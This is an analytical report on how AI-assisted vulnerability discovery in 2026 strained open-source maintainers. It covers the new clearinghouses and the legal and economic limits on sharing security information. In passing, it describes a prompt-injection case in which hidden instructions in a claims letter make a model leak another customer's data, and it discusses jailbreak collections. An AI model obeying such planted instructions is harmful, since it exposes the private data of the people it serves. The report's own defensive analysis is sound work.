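A vulnerability report describes a flaw in a team's own software, ideally before any attacker finds it, whereas a warning about an attacker helps the team defend itself during an attack. In 2026, AI models made vulnerability reports so easy to produce that some open-source projects received far more than their maintainers could handle.

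### From private report to installed fix

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the software's developers privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing the details. The CERT Coordination Center has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*.

Suppose a researcher finds that a damaged image file can crash an image library with three maintainers, and that an attacker might be able to use the flaw to break into a system. The researcher's report then goes through five steps.

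| Step | What happens | Who spends the time |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The researcher writes to a private address and explains how to reproduce the crash | Mostly the researcher |
| Confirmation | A maintainer reproduces the crash, checks whether an attacker could exploit it, and looks for earlier reports of the same flaw | Maintainers |
| Fix | A maintainer writes a patch in private, tests it, and adapts it to older versions still in use | Maintainers |
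| Release | The project publishes the new version and an advisory, usually with a CVE number that identifies the flaw in public lists | Maintainers |
| Installation | Everyone who uses the library finds their copies, tests the new version and installs it | Users |

Maintainers also have to prepare for vulnerability reports. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* advises them to write a security policy, choose who will handle reports, arrange a private place to work on patches, and find a contact who can issue CVE numbers. It also suggests keeping a list of people to warn before disclosing a vulnerability publicly. OpenSearch's *Documenting our security issue response process* (2022) says such a list requires a trade-off, because telling too many people early is itself a risk.

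A published fix protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* therefore gives affected users time, where possible, to apply a fix before the public announcement. That can work for a manufacturer that knows its customers, but the image library's maintainers don't know who most of their users are, and anyone can read the corrected code.

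Installing a fix can take more labor than all the other steps together. Kumari, in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, reports an estimate by IBM and Red Hat for a hypothetical flaw in a common Java tool. In that estimate, 285,000 applications might use a vulnerable version, and fixing each one separately could take 5.7 million hours, or 20 hours per application. Both companies sell a service that would save customers some of this work, so the estimate may be too high. But even two hours per application would total more than half a million hours.

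### What AI-assisted discovery changed in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts of flaws found by AI. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the latest version of Anthropic's public dashboard (2026), and a copy of the dashboard preserved in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

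| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596, in 281 projects | 5,087, in 680 projects |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

The two figures in the first row aren't quite comparable, because the May figure covers only Mythos Preview and the November figure covers all of Anthropic's models.

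Between these dates, reported flaws rose by about 3,500 and patches by 532, or roughly 23 patches a week. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 remaining flaws, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. These figures somewhat overstate the backlog. Many reports are recent, Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without an advisory, and some reports don't need a patch because they are wrong or concern code that attackers can't reach.

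By May 22, maintainers had patched a slightly larger share of the more serious flaws, fixing 75 of the 530 (14%) that Anthropic or others rated high or critical. These flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Human capacity also limits how quickly reports go out. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 flaws through this process, partly because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report more. It sent the other 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without this check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

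These are Anthropic's own counts, and outsiders have had trouble verifying them. In June, Schneier (2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*) found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding that it has reported or plans to report, so people can later check that nobody has rewritten it, but they can't judge the finding until Anthropic reveals it. The security company VulnCheck examined the findings revealed so far and found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

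Duplicate reports are another problem. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the number of reported flaws fell between October and November because Anthropic discovered that many were duplicates of its own findings. If one company with paid reviewers can report the same flaw twice, a project that hears from dozens of unconnected researchers will have a harder time with duplicates.

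The OpenSSL project received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and as many as 70 a month by August 2026. In an article for Infosecurity Magazine, OpenSSL counted a little over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, of which 43 led to a published CVE. The monthly figures include enquiries, so they don't match the yearly count exactly. About nine out of ten reports didn't lead to a CVE, but someone still had to read, investigate and answer them. Showing that nobody can exploit a supposed flaw sometimes takes longer than confirming a real one.

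For a while, maintainers complained mainly about the quality of vulnerability reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data transfer tool cURL, stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026 because so many were worthless and written by AI. Christopher Robinson, chief security architect at OpenSSF, told Infosecurity Magazine that the problem changed in the spring, when better models began to produce many reports of real flaws. Stenberg also came to see the value of AI tools.

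### How many hours the reports take

OpenSSL doesn't say how long it spends on each report. If the average is three hours, 70 reports a month would take 210 hours. An employee who works 1,800 hours a year works 150 hours a month, so handling the reports would take 1.4 full-time employees. Nine reports a month would have taken 27 hours.

To see what kind of help would save the most time, suppose that a maintainer needs two hours to assess each of the 70 reports, and that seven of them are real and take another ten hours each to fix, test and release. The total is again 210 hours. Suppose also that 21 of the reports are duplicates, and that a tested fix from outside cuts the work on a real flaw from ten hours to four, since the project still has to review and release the fix.

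| Help the project receives | Reports to assess | Hours assessing | Hours fixing and releasing | Total hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 140 | 70 | 210 |
| Duplicates removed | 49 | 98 | 70 | 168 |
| Tested fixes supplied | 70 | 140 | 28 | 168 |
| Both | 49 | 98 | 28 | 126 |
| Both, with invalid reports removed as well | 7 | 14 | 28 | 42 |

Removing duplicates and supplying tested fixes would together reduce the work to less than one full-time job. Removing invalid reports would save even more, because they take most of the team's time in this example. But a volunteer who gives five hours a week has about 22 hours a month, so even 42 hours would be too much. Many important projects have few people to share the work. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers.

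The saving from removing duplicates is the least certain of these. A maintainer who recognizes a duplicate immediately may lose only five minutes, and it's unclear how common duplicates are. In May, Linus Torvalds, who founded Linux, said its private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. Chainguard, a company that sells secured versions of open-source software, says findings rarely overlap, even though they often concern the same libraries. Both could be right, since the Linux kernel attracts far more researchers than most projects.

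More accurate reports could greatly increase maintainers' total workload. If 63 of the 70 reports described real flaws, fixing them would take 630 hours a month, and the project would need about five full-time people. Tested fixes would then save 378 hours a month, while filtering out invalid reports would save almost no time. Anthropic's 94% confirmation rate suggests that some projects may be moving toward this situation, although the rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may decide not to fix.

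Organizations that have paid staff and control their own code have coped better with vulnerability reports. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. It also says that organizations using its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. These are Anthropic's claims about its own products, but open-source projects had far fewer patches by the same date, at 97. The gap probably depends more on who was available to fix the flaws than on how hard they were to fix.

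### What the clearinghouses deliver

A clearinghouse collects vulnerability reports, checks them, removes duplicates and coordinates fixes. It can therefore provide several of the kinds of help in the labor example, but the four main clearinghouses launched in 2026 differ in whom they help.

| | Gold Eagle | Akrites | Lightwell | Athena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | US government | Linux Foundation | IBM and Red Hat | Chainguard |
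| Funding | Existing federal resources | Seed money from the Alpha-Omega fund; money and staff from members | $5 billion and 20,000 engineers, according to the companies | Chainguard has pledged $50 million and 100 engineers to open source generally |
| Access | Anyone can report a flaw | Members must contribute money or engineers | Mainly paying customers | Coalition members |
| Do fixes return to the original project? | It coordinates fixes with developers | Yes, on the maintainers' terms | Promised, but the project may decline them | Promised, after members are protected |
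| Claimed results | Has received reports, but gave no number at launch | None published by August | Over 400 flaws fixed in Java libraries | Over 40,000 flaws "processed" by early July |

No outside body appears to have verified any of these results.

Gold Eagle, which the White House announced in July, is the federal group for sharing flaws found by AI. People submit reports through VINCE, an online system the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate disclosures, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Gold Eagle validates the reports and removes duplicates, and the rest become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. If this works, it could remove most of the assessment hours in the example above, but the maintainers would still have to write most of the fixes.

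The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" but announced no new money for the people who write patches. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called such promises overblown but said the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. That assessment seems fair, because a short list of confirmed, serious flaws is valuable even without fixes, but a project without a maintainer still has no one to write them.

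The Linux Foundation's (2026) Akrites initiative comes closest to what an overworked project needs, because its planned shared response team would check flaws, work on fixes and return them to each project. Its founding members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the banks Citi and JPMorganChase. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, said Akrites would start accepting reports in September, but it doesn't appear to have published any results since.

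Some open-source developers fear that the companies behind Akrites will take control away from maintainers. On a public security mailing list, Eli Schwartz said he had heard that Akrites would publish its own fixed versions if projects didn't act fast enough. Wheeler (2026) replied by pointing to the official announcement, which says fixes will go back to the original project. The same announcement limits Akrites' role as "maintainer of last resort" to critical packages without an active maintainer. This answers the objection if Akrites is careful about deciding who is inactive, since a volunteer who takes three weeks to answer an email may be on vacation.

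Lightwell is mainly a service for large companies that run old versions of open-source software. A customer reports a flaw in a particular version, and Red Hat develops a fix, discusses it with the original project, and delivers a signed copy to the customer. Premium customers need access to a model such as Mythos and must bring their own vulnerability reports, which rules out most startups. Red Hat says it has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It is unclear from this claim how many of those fixes the original projects have accepted.

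IBM and Red Hat have promised that Lightwell will offer every patch to the original project and have people, not bots, explain it to the maintainers. If the maintainers don't want the patch, Lightwell will keep it for its customers, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*. This respects the maintainers' decision but may leave everyone else exposed to the vulnerability. The share of its patches that projects release would be a better measure of Lightwell's public value than its $5 billion budget.

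Athena grew out of requests from BNY and JPMorganChase, which had found more flaws in open-source packages than they could fix. Members pool their findings, and Chainguard patches the software privately and rebuilds it for them. Other members, such as network companies, can block attacks on these flaws in the meantime. Chainguard's figure of 40,000 flaws "processed" by early July may include many findings that nobody had confirmed or fixed, since it exceeds the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic had counted by November.

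Gold Eagle and Akrites could help the three-person image library directly. Lightwell and Athena would help if one of their customers used the library and their engineers brought the maintainers a working patch. The insurance startup probably wouldn't join any of the four, but it would benefit when the public version of a library it uses gets a fix.

### Keeping thousands of unpublished flaws in one place

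A list of serious unfixed flaws would be extremely useful to a foreign intelligence service or criminal group. A security specialist interviewed for TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* warned that a large central database would attract state-sponsored attackers. In late July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the government had not yet explained what confidentiality protections would apply to submissions. Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* argues that the US government and most private organizations still lack basic processes for handling vulnerabilities.

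In an essay in The Hacker News, Chainguard acknowledges the danger, calling a poorly defended collection a "skeleton key", but argues that a clearinghouse should hold each flaw only briefly. It says it is failing if its own collection is growing. Shorter holding times reduce what an intruder could find. If 100 flaws arrive each week, an intruder would find about 200 if each stays secret for two weeks, but 1,200 if each stays secret for twelve.

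This is a good standard, but Chainguard can't meet it alone. It can patch its members' copies within days, but the flaw usually has to stay secret until the original project can release a fix, which may take a volunteer months. Outsiders could judge Chainguard's promise only if it published how many undisclosed flaws it holds and how long they remain undisclosed.

Leaving each finder to hold their own reports isn't safe either, because each finder's computer is another place to steal the details from, and other people may discover the same flaws independently. VulnCheck worries that attackers will find and exploit some of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog before Anthropic reports them. A clearinghouse could reduce the overall danger if it gets fixes released quickly, but it would add to the danger if it mostly stores reports.

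### Giving paying customers fixes first

Athena's members receive repaired software before the public learns of the flaw. A member bank could be protected for weeks while the insurance startup ran the same library without knowing it was vulnerable. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* instead follows the principle that everyone with a relevant role, including maintainers, vendors and service providers, should receive critical information at the same time.

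Chainguard responds that a fix reveals the flaw. It says that in its own experiments, it took less than an hour to get from a published advisory to a working exploit. An operator can therefore share fixes early only with organizations that it can vet and that agree to keep them secret. Protecting those organizations before publication is better than leaving everyone exposed when attackers start using the fix to develop an exploit.

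This is a reasonable case for giving some users early access, and Linux distributions already exchange advance warnings on a private mailing list. It's a weaker case for selecting those users by their ability to pay, because a small water utility may need an early fix more than a large software company does. Every extra member also makes a leak more likely, including those who join mainly because their competitors have.

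A company that sells early access to fixes also benefits from a longer secret period, which makes its service more valuable. There's no evidence that any operator has delayed a disclosure for this reason. Operators could ease the concern by publishing the average number of days between releasing a fix to members and releasing it to everyone.

IBM offers Lightwell Network, its less restrictive service, free to more than 185 research universities and 100 nonprofits and think tanks. The offer doesn't cover startups or volunteer projects in general, so they still depend on fixes being contributed back to the public version.

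### Help that goes directly to maintainers

In OpenAI's Patch the Planet program, security engineers from OpenAI and partners such as the security company Trail of Bits work with open-source maintainers to check suspected flaws and improve the systems that build and test their software. Participating projects include Python, Go, cURL and the cryptography library pyca/cryptography, according to Techzine. OpenAI provides GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model specialized for security work, and says the program helps maintainers release fixes.

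This help addresses the most time-consuming parts of the labor example, because an engineer who knows the project can both reject invalid reports and prepare a fix. But Techzine's account doesn't include the hours maintainers have saved or the number of fixes they have released. Well-known projects also attract such help more easily than an obscure library with one maintainer. Grants could reach some of the lesser-known projects. In March, seven technology organizations provided $12.5 million to help maintainers handle reports, according to the Atlantic Council.

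Outside engineers don save maintainers much time until the project trusts them. Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, told Higgins in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* that helping means creating and testing the fix and then working with the project, and he considers working with the project the tricky part. A maintainer who has never met the person sending a patch must check every line, because a malicious patch could do more harm than the flaw it claims to fix.

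Anthropic offers some similar help with its own reports. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits it to including a possible patch where it has one, and to trying to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many findings. But Anthropic is also shortening its deadline for publishing details, which is 90 days for reports sent before January 1, 2027. For reports sent from that date, it aims to publish after 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, or sooner if a patch comes out.

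One argument for a shorter deadline is that keeping a flaw secret protects users less when other people with similar tools can find it. But maintainers may not have enough hours to meet that deadline. Suppose the image library's three volunteers each have five hours a week and a real flaw takes twelve hours to assess and fix. They can deal with about five flaws in 30 days. If Anthropic sends 20 serious ones at once, it may publish the details of most of them before there's a fix.

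Anthropic may extend its disclosure deadline by 14 days for maintainers who are making progress, and it can adjust the deadline for unusually complex fixes. But if nobody answers within 15 days, it aims to refer the report to an outside coordinator and publish the details when the deadline expires. A small project should therefore answer quickly, even if it can't start work yet, and tell Anthropic how many reports it can handle each month.

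## Why competing developers hold security information back

Some developers have the time to share security information but don't, perhaps because their competitors, customers and regulators could read the reports.

### What a report costs the sender

Suppose an attacker sends the insurance startup a claims letter with hidden instructions, and the startup's model replies with details from someone else's letter. Three competitors have adapted the same open-weight model and probably have the same flaw. An engineer could write them a useful warning in an hour, but the startup would have to consider more than the engineer's time. The right-hand column of the table below is an assessment.

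| Cost | How it could arise | Weight for a startup |
|---|---|---|
| Lost trade secrets | The warning explains how the startup prepares letters for its model | Slight if its methods are mostly public |
| Help to a rival | Competitors fix the flaw without spending days finding it | Moderate |
| Damaged reputation | An insurer hears about the leak and leaves | Heavy |
| Lawsuits | The warning becomes evidence in a claim over the leaked letter | Heavy |
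| Regulatory attention | A privacy regulator asks what else leaked | Moderate, mostly in staff time |
| Antitrust exposure | Someone alleges that the four firms used the exchange to collude | A penalty is very unlikely, but legal advice is expensive |

Reputation probably matters most. If the startup has ten customers of equal size, losing one means losing a tenth of its revenue, while losing a customer of that size would hardly affect a large laboratory. But not all of this risk comes from sharing, because the startup may have to tell the affected insurer anyway. After that, a warning to competitors reveals less than it first seems to.

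Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, discourages sharing mainly because it is hard to interpret. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) explains that whether a collaboration is legal depends so much on the facts that company lawyers can't simply let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere. It adds that startups may find this harder because they have less money for legal review. A ten-hour review at $500 an hour would cost $5,000, slightly more than the startup's whole first-year cash budget for its eight security controls. The investment firm a16z's *Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) similarly says that an investigation can be extremely expensive even when the company did nothing illegal. a16z invests in startups and wants rules that favor them, but that doesn't make its point wrong.

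The amount of sharing that antitrust fears prevent is hard to measure because, as the International Center for Law & Economics notes, most of the harm lies in collaborations that never happen. The Center cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models but included only released ones, perhaps because of antitrust concerns. The companies also had an obvious commercial reason not to show a rival their unreleased models, so the example doesn't show whether antitrust concerns played a part.

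### Why two firms may both stay silent

These losses can stop an exchange that would help everyone. Suppose firms A and B each gain 10 from reading the other's report and lose 4 by disclosing their own.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | Each gains 6 | A loses 4, B gains 10 |
| **A withholds** | A gains 10, B loses 4 | Neither gains anything |

If developers A and B meet only once, neither will share security information. Whatever B does, A is better off by 4 if it withholds, and the same is true of B. Both end up with nothing, although they would have had 6 each if both had shared.

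Firms can have reason to share if they face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each firm shares until the other withholds, then never shares again. A firm that withholds gets 10 this round instead of 6, a gain of 4, but loses 6 in every later round. If it values each round at *d* times the one before, those later losses are worth 6*d*/(1 − *d*) today. Sharing is stable when they at least equal the gain of 4, which happens when *d* is 0.4 or more.

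The value of *d* includes the chance that there will be another round. A startup might value a guaranteed next round at 0.75 of the present one but have only a 50% chance of surviving as a separate company. Its *d* is then 0.375, which is just too low. Firms must also be able to tell when another firm withholds information, which is often difficult because a firm that reports nothing may have found nothing.

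If B is small and its reports are worth only 1 to A, then A gains 1 from B's reports and loses 4 by sharing its own, a net loss of 3 in every round. A has no reason to continue, however much it values the future. If B's reports are worth *v* to A, then A will keep sharing only if its *d* is at least 4/*v*, which is 0.4 when *v* is 10 and 0.8 when *v* is 5. When *v* is 4 or less, reciprocity can't sustain sharing.

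B would still gain 10 from A's reports, so excluding it is wasteful. If only A sends reports, their combined gain is 6. If both do, it falls to 3, because B's report costs 4 to disclose and is worth only 1 to A. In this example, it makes sense for B to send nothing and pay A a fee between 4 and 10. The fee could be much lower if A has already written the report for someone else, since the main added risk to A is then that B will leak it.

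A small developer's reports can still be important. An early warning from LiteLLM's maintainers could be worth far more than 10 to a large company that uses the library. The problem mainly affects firms like the insurance startup, which learn about attacks that large companies have often already seen.

### Two economic models of sharing

In a 2003 economic model of security information sharing, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn assume that each firm tries to minimize the total of its security spending and its expected losses from break-ins. When firms share information, each benefits from part of what the other has spent on security. The firms in the model don't compete for customers.

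Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn find that firms spend less on security when they share security information. Total security can still rise, depending on how much useful information passes between them, and a firm can reach the same level of security for less money. But each firm would prefer to receive information without sending any. If nothing discourages this free-riding, firms share too little information and spend too little on security.

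Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose added competition in 2005. In their model, two firms sell similar products, decide how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set prices. Customers prefer the more secure product. Gal-Or and Ghose find that sharing and investment reinforce each other, so a firm that shares more also has reason to invest more. Sharing is also more valuable when the firms' products are closer substitutes, and large firms benefit from it more than small ones.

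In some models, shared information replaces a firm's own spending, while in others it makes that spending more worthwhile. Each result seems right for some kinds of information. If a competitor sends the insurance startup a tested fix, the startup can spend less time writing one. A description of how attackers behave helps only if the startup keeps logs to search, so receiving one gives the startup a reason to improve its logging.

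Gal-Or and Ghose's result about competition is surprising because people usually expect close rivals to share less. It depends on customers noticing better security and paying for it. An insurer that sends its suppliers a detailed questionnaire may do both, but someone who installs a free library usually won't. Their result about size is less encouraging for startups. In the example above, the small firm was eager to join and the large one refused, but their model suggests that the small firm may also have less to gain. Neither model uses data from real firms, so both are better for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting what AI developers will do.

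### What the 2015 Act protects

The 2015 Act is meant to reduce the legal risks of sharing security information. It lets companies share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with the government or with each other. Cyber threat indicators include signs of an attack, methods of getting around a security control, and vulnerabilities. Defensive measures include tools such as a rule that detects or blocks an attack.

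The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 limits lawsuits over sharing security information and exempts that information from public records requests, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. A company that shares information also keeps its legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with its lawyers confidential. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that the Act restricts how regulators can use the information. The Act's antitrust exemption lets private companies share this information and help each other respond to threats, as long as they do so for cybersecurity purposes.

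These protections cover sharing information about an incident, but not the incident. If the insurance startup reports the attack properly, nobody can successfully sue it for sending the report, but the person whose claims letter leaked may still be able to sue over the leak. Before sharing, the startup must remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat. With many claims letters to check, this could take longer than writing the report.

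The Act originally ran for ten years, and Congress has since let it lapse twice.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The original Act expired |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress extended it through January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | It expired again |
| February 3, 2026 | President Trump signed an extension through September 30, 2026 |
| Autumn 2026 | Congress extended it through December 11, 2026 |

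Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) records the first extension. The February law applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. This protected companies that had kept sharing during the first lapse, but they couldn't have known at the time that it would. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reports the latest extension, which keeps the Act in force until December 11.

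A longer renewal has support from both parties but has stalled in the Senate. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, won't agree to one without an amendment barring the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. The defense bill that the House passed would bypass the dispute by extending the Act through 2035, and would also add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked Congress in November to keep that provision, but the Senate had not yet begun debating its own version of the bill.

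The lapses seem to have done less damage than some people feared. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warned that private exchanges of threat information might collapse without the Act. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change," but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share. This would affect startups most, because established members already have contracts, contacts and a lawyer's approval, while a startup that asks its lawyer today will hear that the Act's protection may end within days.

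### Misuse findings and model evaluations

The 2015 Act concerns threats to computer systems and the information on them. Many AI security findings fit that description, but a model can also be dangerous when nobody has broken into anything. The table below gives one reading of the Act's definitions, which courts have not yet applied to most of the situations listed.

| Information | Does the 2015 Act cover it? |
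|---|---|
| The hash of a malicious package | Yes |
| A flaw in software that runs models | Yes |
| A letter that makes a model reveal another customer's data | Probably, because it gets past a security control |
| Signs that someone is copying a model's abilities through thousands of accounts | Uncertain |
| A prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a toxin | Doubtful, unless it also threatens a computer system |
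| Test results showing that a model could help a chemist make a weapon | Probably not |
| An agreement to delay a dangerous model | No |

It is unclear whether the Act covers distillation, because it excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use. A company that wants to copy a model may do little more than open accounts under false names and ask the model many questions. If the company also steals login details, the argument that the Act applies is much stronger.

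Experts disagree about how large the gap is. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI developers need, but he wants Congress to add subjects such as distillation. *Just Security* says the Act doesn't cover current AI risks, and a summary from Senator Schiff's office (2026) says that sharing information about AI threats has no protection equivalent to the one for cyber threats. Schiff is sponsoring a bill to create that protection, and the people who wrote the *Just Security* article advised on it, so both have reason to emphasize the gap. Daniel's position fits the Act's text better. A startup can share information about most ordinary attacks on its systems under the existing law, but the law may not cover the university chemistry group's test results.

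In July 2026, Schiff and Senator Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would let companies exchange information about six kinds of AI risk without violating antitrust law. These include theft or distillation by certain foreign countries, help with weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer control. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model's release if they first notified the Justice Department.

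The bill would give a startup only limited help. It works as a defense in court, so a company that is sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. It also covers only antitrust, leaving out the 2015 Act's wider protection from lawsuits over sharing. A firm that receives information would need reasonable internal controls on its use, which adds to the same engineer's work. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a Bloomberg report that lawmakers have added the proposal to the annual defense bill, but the proposal doesn't appear to have become law.

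### How much antitrust risk is there?

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust law shouldn't impede legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement concerned technical information, such as signs of attacks and ways to block them. The statement didn't cover prices, customers, costs or business plans, and left open whether competitors may coordinate the pace of AI development or the timing of releases.

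The 2014 statement describes what the federal agencies intend to do, but as Just Security points out, it can't stop private companies or states from suing. Companies lost some reassurance in December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in 2026 but had not issued one by August.

The actual legal risk of sharing an ordinary warning seems small. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that legitimate security work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't need one for its safety discussions with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless wants a narrow exemption, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for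 Antitrust Waiver*. These positions are easier to reconcile if the companies have different activities in mind. Exchanging a malicious letter among four competitors is much like what the agencies approved in 2014, but an agreement among them not to release a product until June would restrict supply, which antitrust law exists to prevent.

Even a small risk can deter people. Lawfare argues that the mere perception that regulators might act can stop a cautious company. The current head of the antitrust division has offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern, and companies can ask the department to review a plan formally. But a formal review often takes months, and a startup that has just found an attack needs an answer that day. Two pages of official examples, including one of a small firm warning a direct competitor, would help the startup more than a meeting or a formal review.

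Companies have also lost some legal protection when they discuss threats with the government. For years they did so through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security shut down in 2025. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that CIPAC's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, omits the liability protections that had made executives willing to discuss incidents in a group. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, said the government needed to address the legal risks that keep companies quiet.

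While the 2015 Act is in force, companies can still send technical threat information under its protection. They have lost protection for wider conversations, such as those about weaknesses a whole industry shares. Few AI startups would join those conversations anyway, but an insurer that says less in them also has less to pass on to its suppliers.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The largest AI developers already have a private channel for security information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), lists Amazon and Meta as the other members. In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share security information. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the members' experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining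 what the agreement would cover.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes three kinds of information that members can share under the agreement: flaws in models, including jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards); threats, such as who is trying to break in and how; and findings about dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The 2015 Act covers findings about dangerous capabilities least well.

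The members appear to have used the agreement, but outsiders can't tell how much. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said they had exchanged information on all three subjects, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It didn't say how many reports they had exchanged or describe any attack that the exchange had stopped. A comment on an online forum, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, notes that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check how the Forum enforces it, if it does.

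There is outside evidence for one use of the exchange. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies used the Forum to share signs of distillation, and OpenAI confirmed that it took part. But Meserole later told Congress that antitrust concerns had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. The exchange had existed for more than a year by then, and countering distillation is evidently the question its members care about most.

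Distillation is also easy to cooperate on, because a company that copies OpenAI's model may copy Anthropic's next, and both lose customers to the copies. Sharing a report that makes the sender look careless, such as an account of an employee who left model weights on an open server, would be a better test of the agreement.

The Forum has no startup members. It planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, but said it would start with other frontier developers. The numerical example would lead us to expect this, because the six members can each offer reports that the others value. Smaller developers mostly benefit indirectly, when a member repairs a model they rent. The insurance startup runs its own copy of an open-weight model, so a repair to GPT-6 Astra doesn't help it.

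The Forum also says it wants to share tools that are too sensitive to publish. For a small team, one of the most useful tools would be a set of known jailbreaks to run against its own model before each release. Vetting the teams that receive it would take work, but far less than admitting each of them to confidential discussions.

### Do security standards keep smaller competitors out?

Some critics think that large companies want more security cooperation partly because it would burden their rivals. A fixed cost takes up a much larger share of a small firm's revenue. The Defense Department expects a small contractor to pay $35,000 a year for outside assessments, which is 1.75% of revenue for a startup with sales of $2 million but less than 0.0002% for a company with sales of $20 billion. The large company might support an assessment requirement even if the requirement did nothing for security.

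*The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, applies this argument to frontier AI. A company that helps decide when a model is too dangerous to release also influences when its competitors can release theirs. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging." According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to set up their own standards body without government oversight. This may add to the suspicion.

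Firms can ignore a voluntary standard, so it excludes no one unless a large customer, a government or a supplier makes it a condition of doing business. Even then, how sera barrier it is depends largely on what it requires. Two-factor login and revoking leaked keys cost little and stop real attacks, and a startup that can't manage them probably shouldn't be handling claims letters. The objection that standards exclude firms is much stronger against a rule that requires every developer to vet its investors or hire an outside laboratory, regardless of what the developer's model can do.

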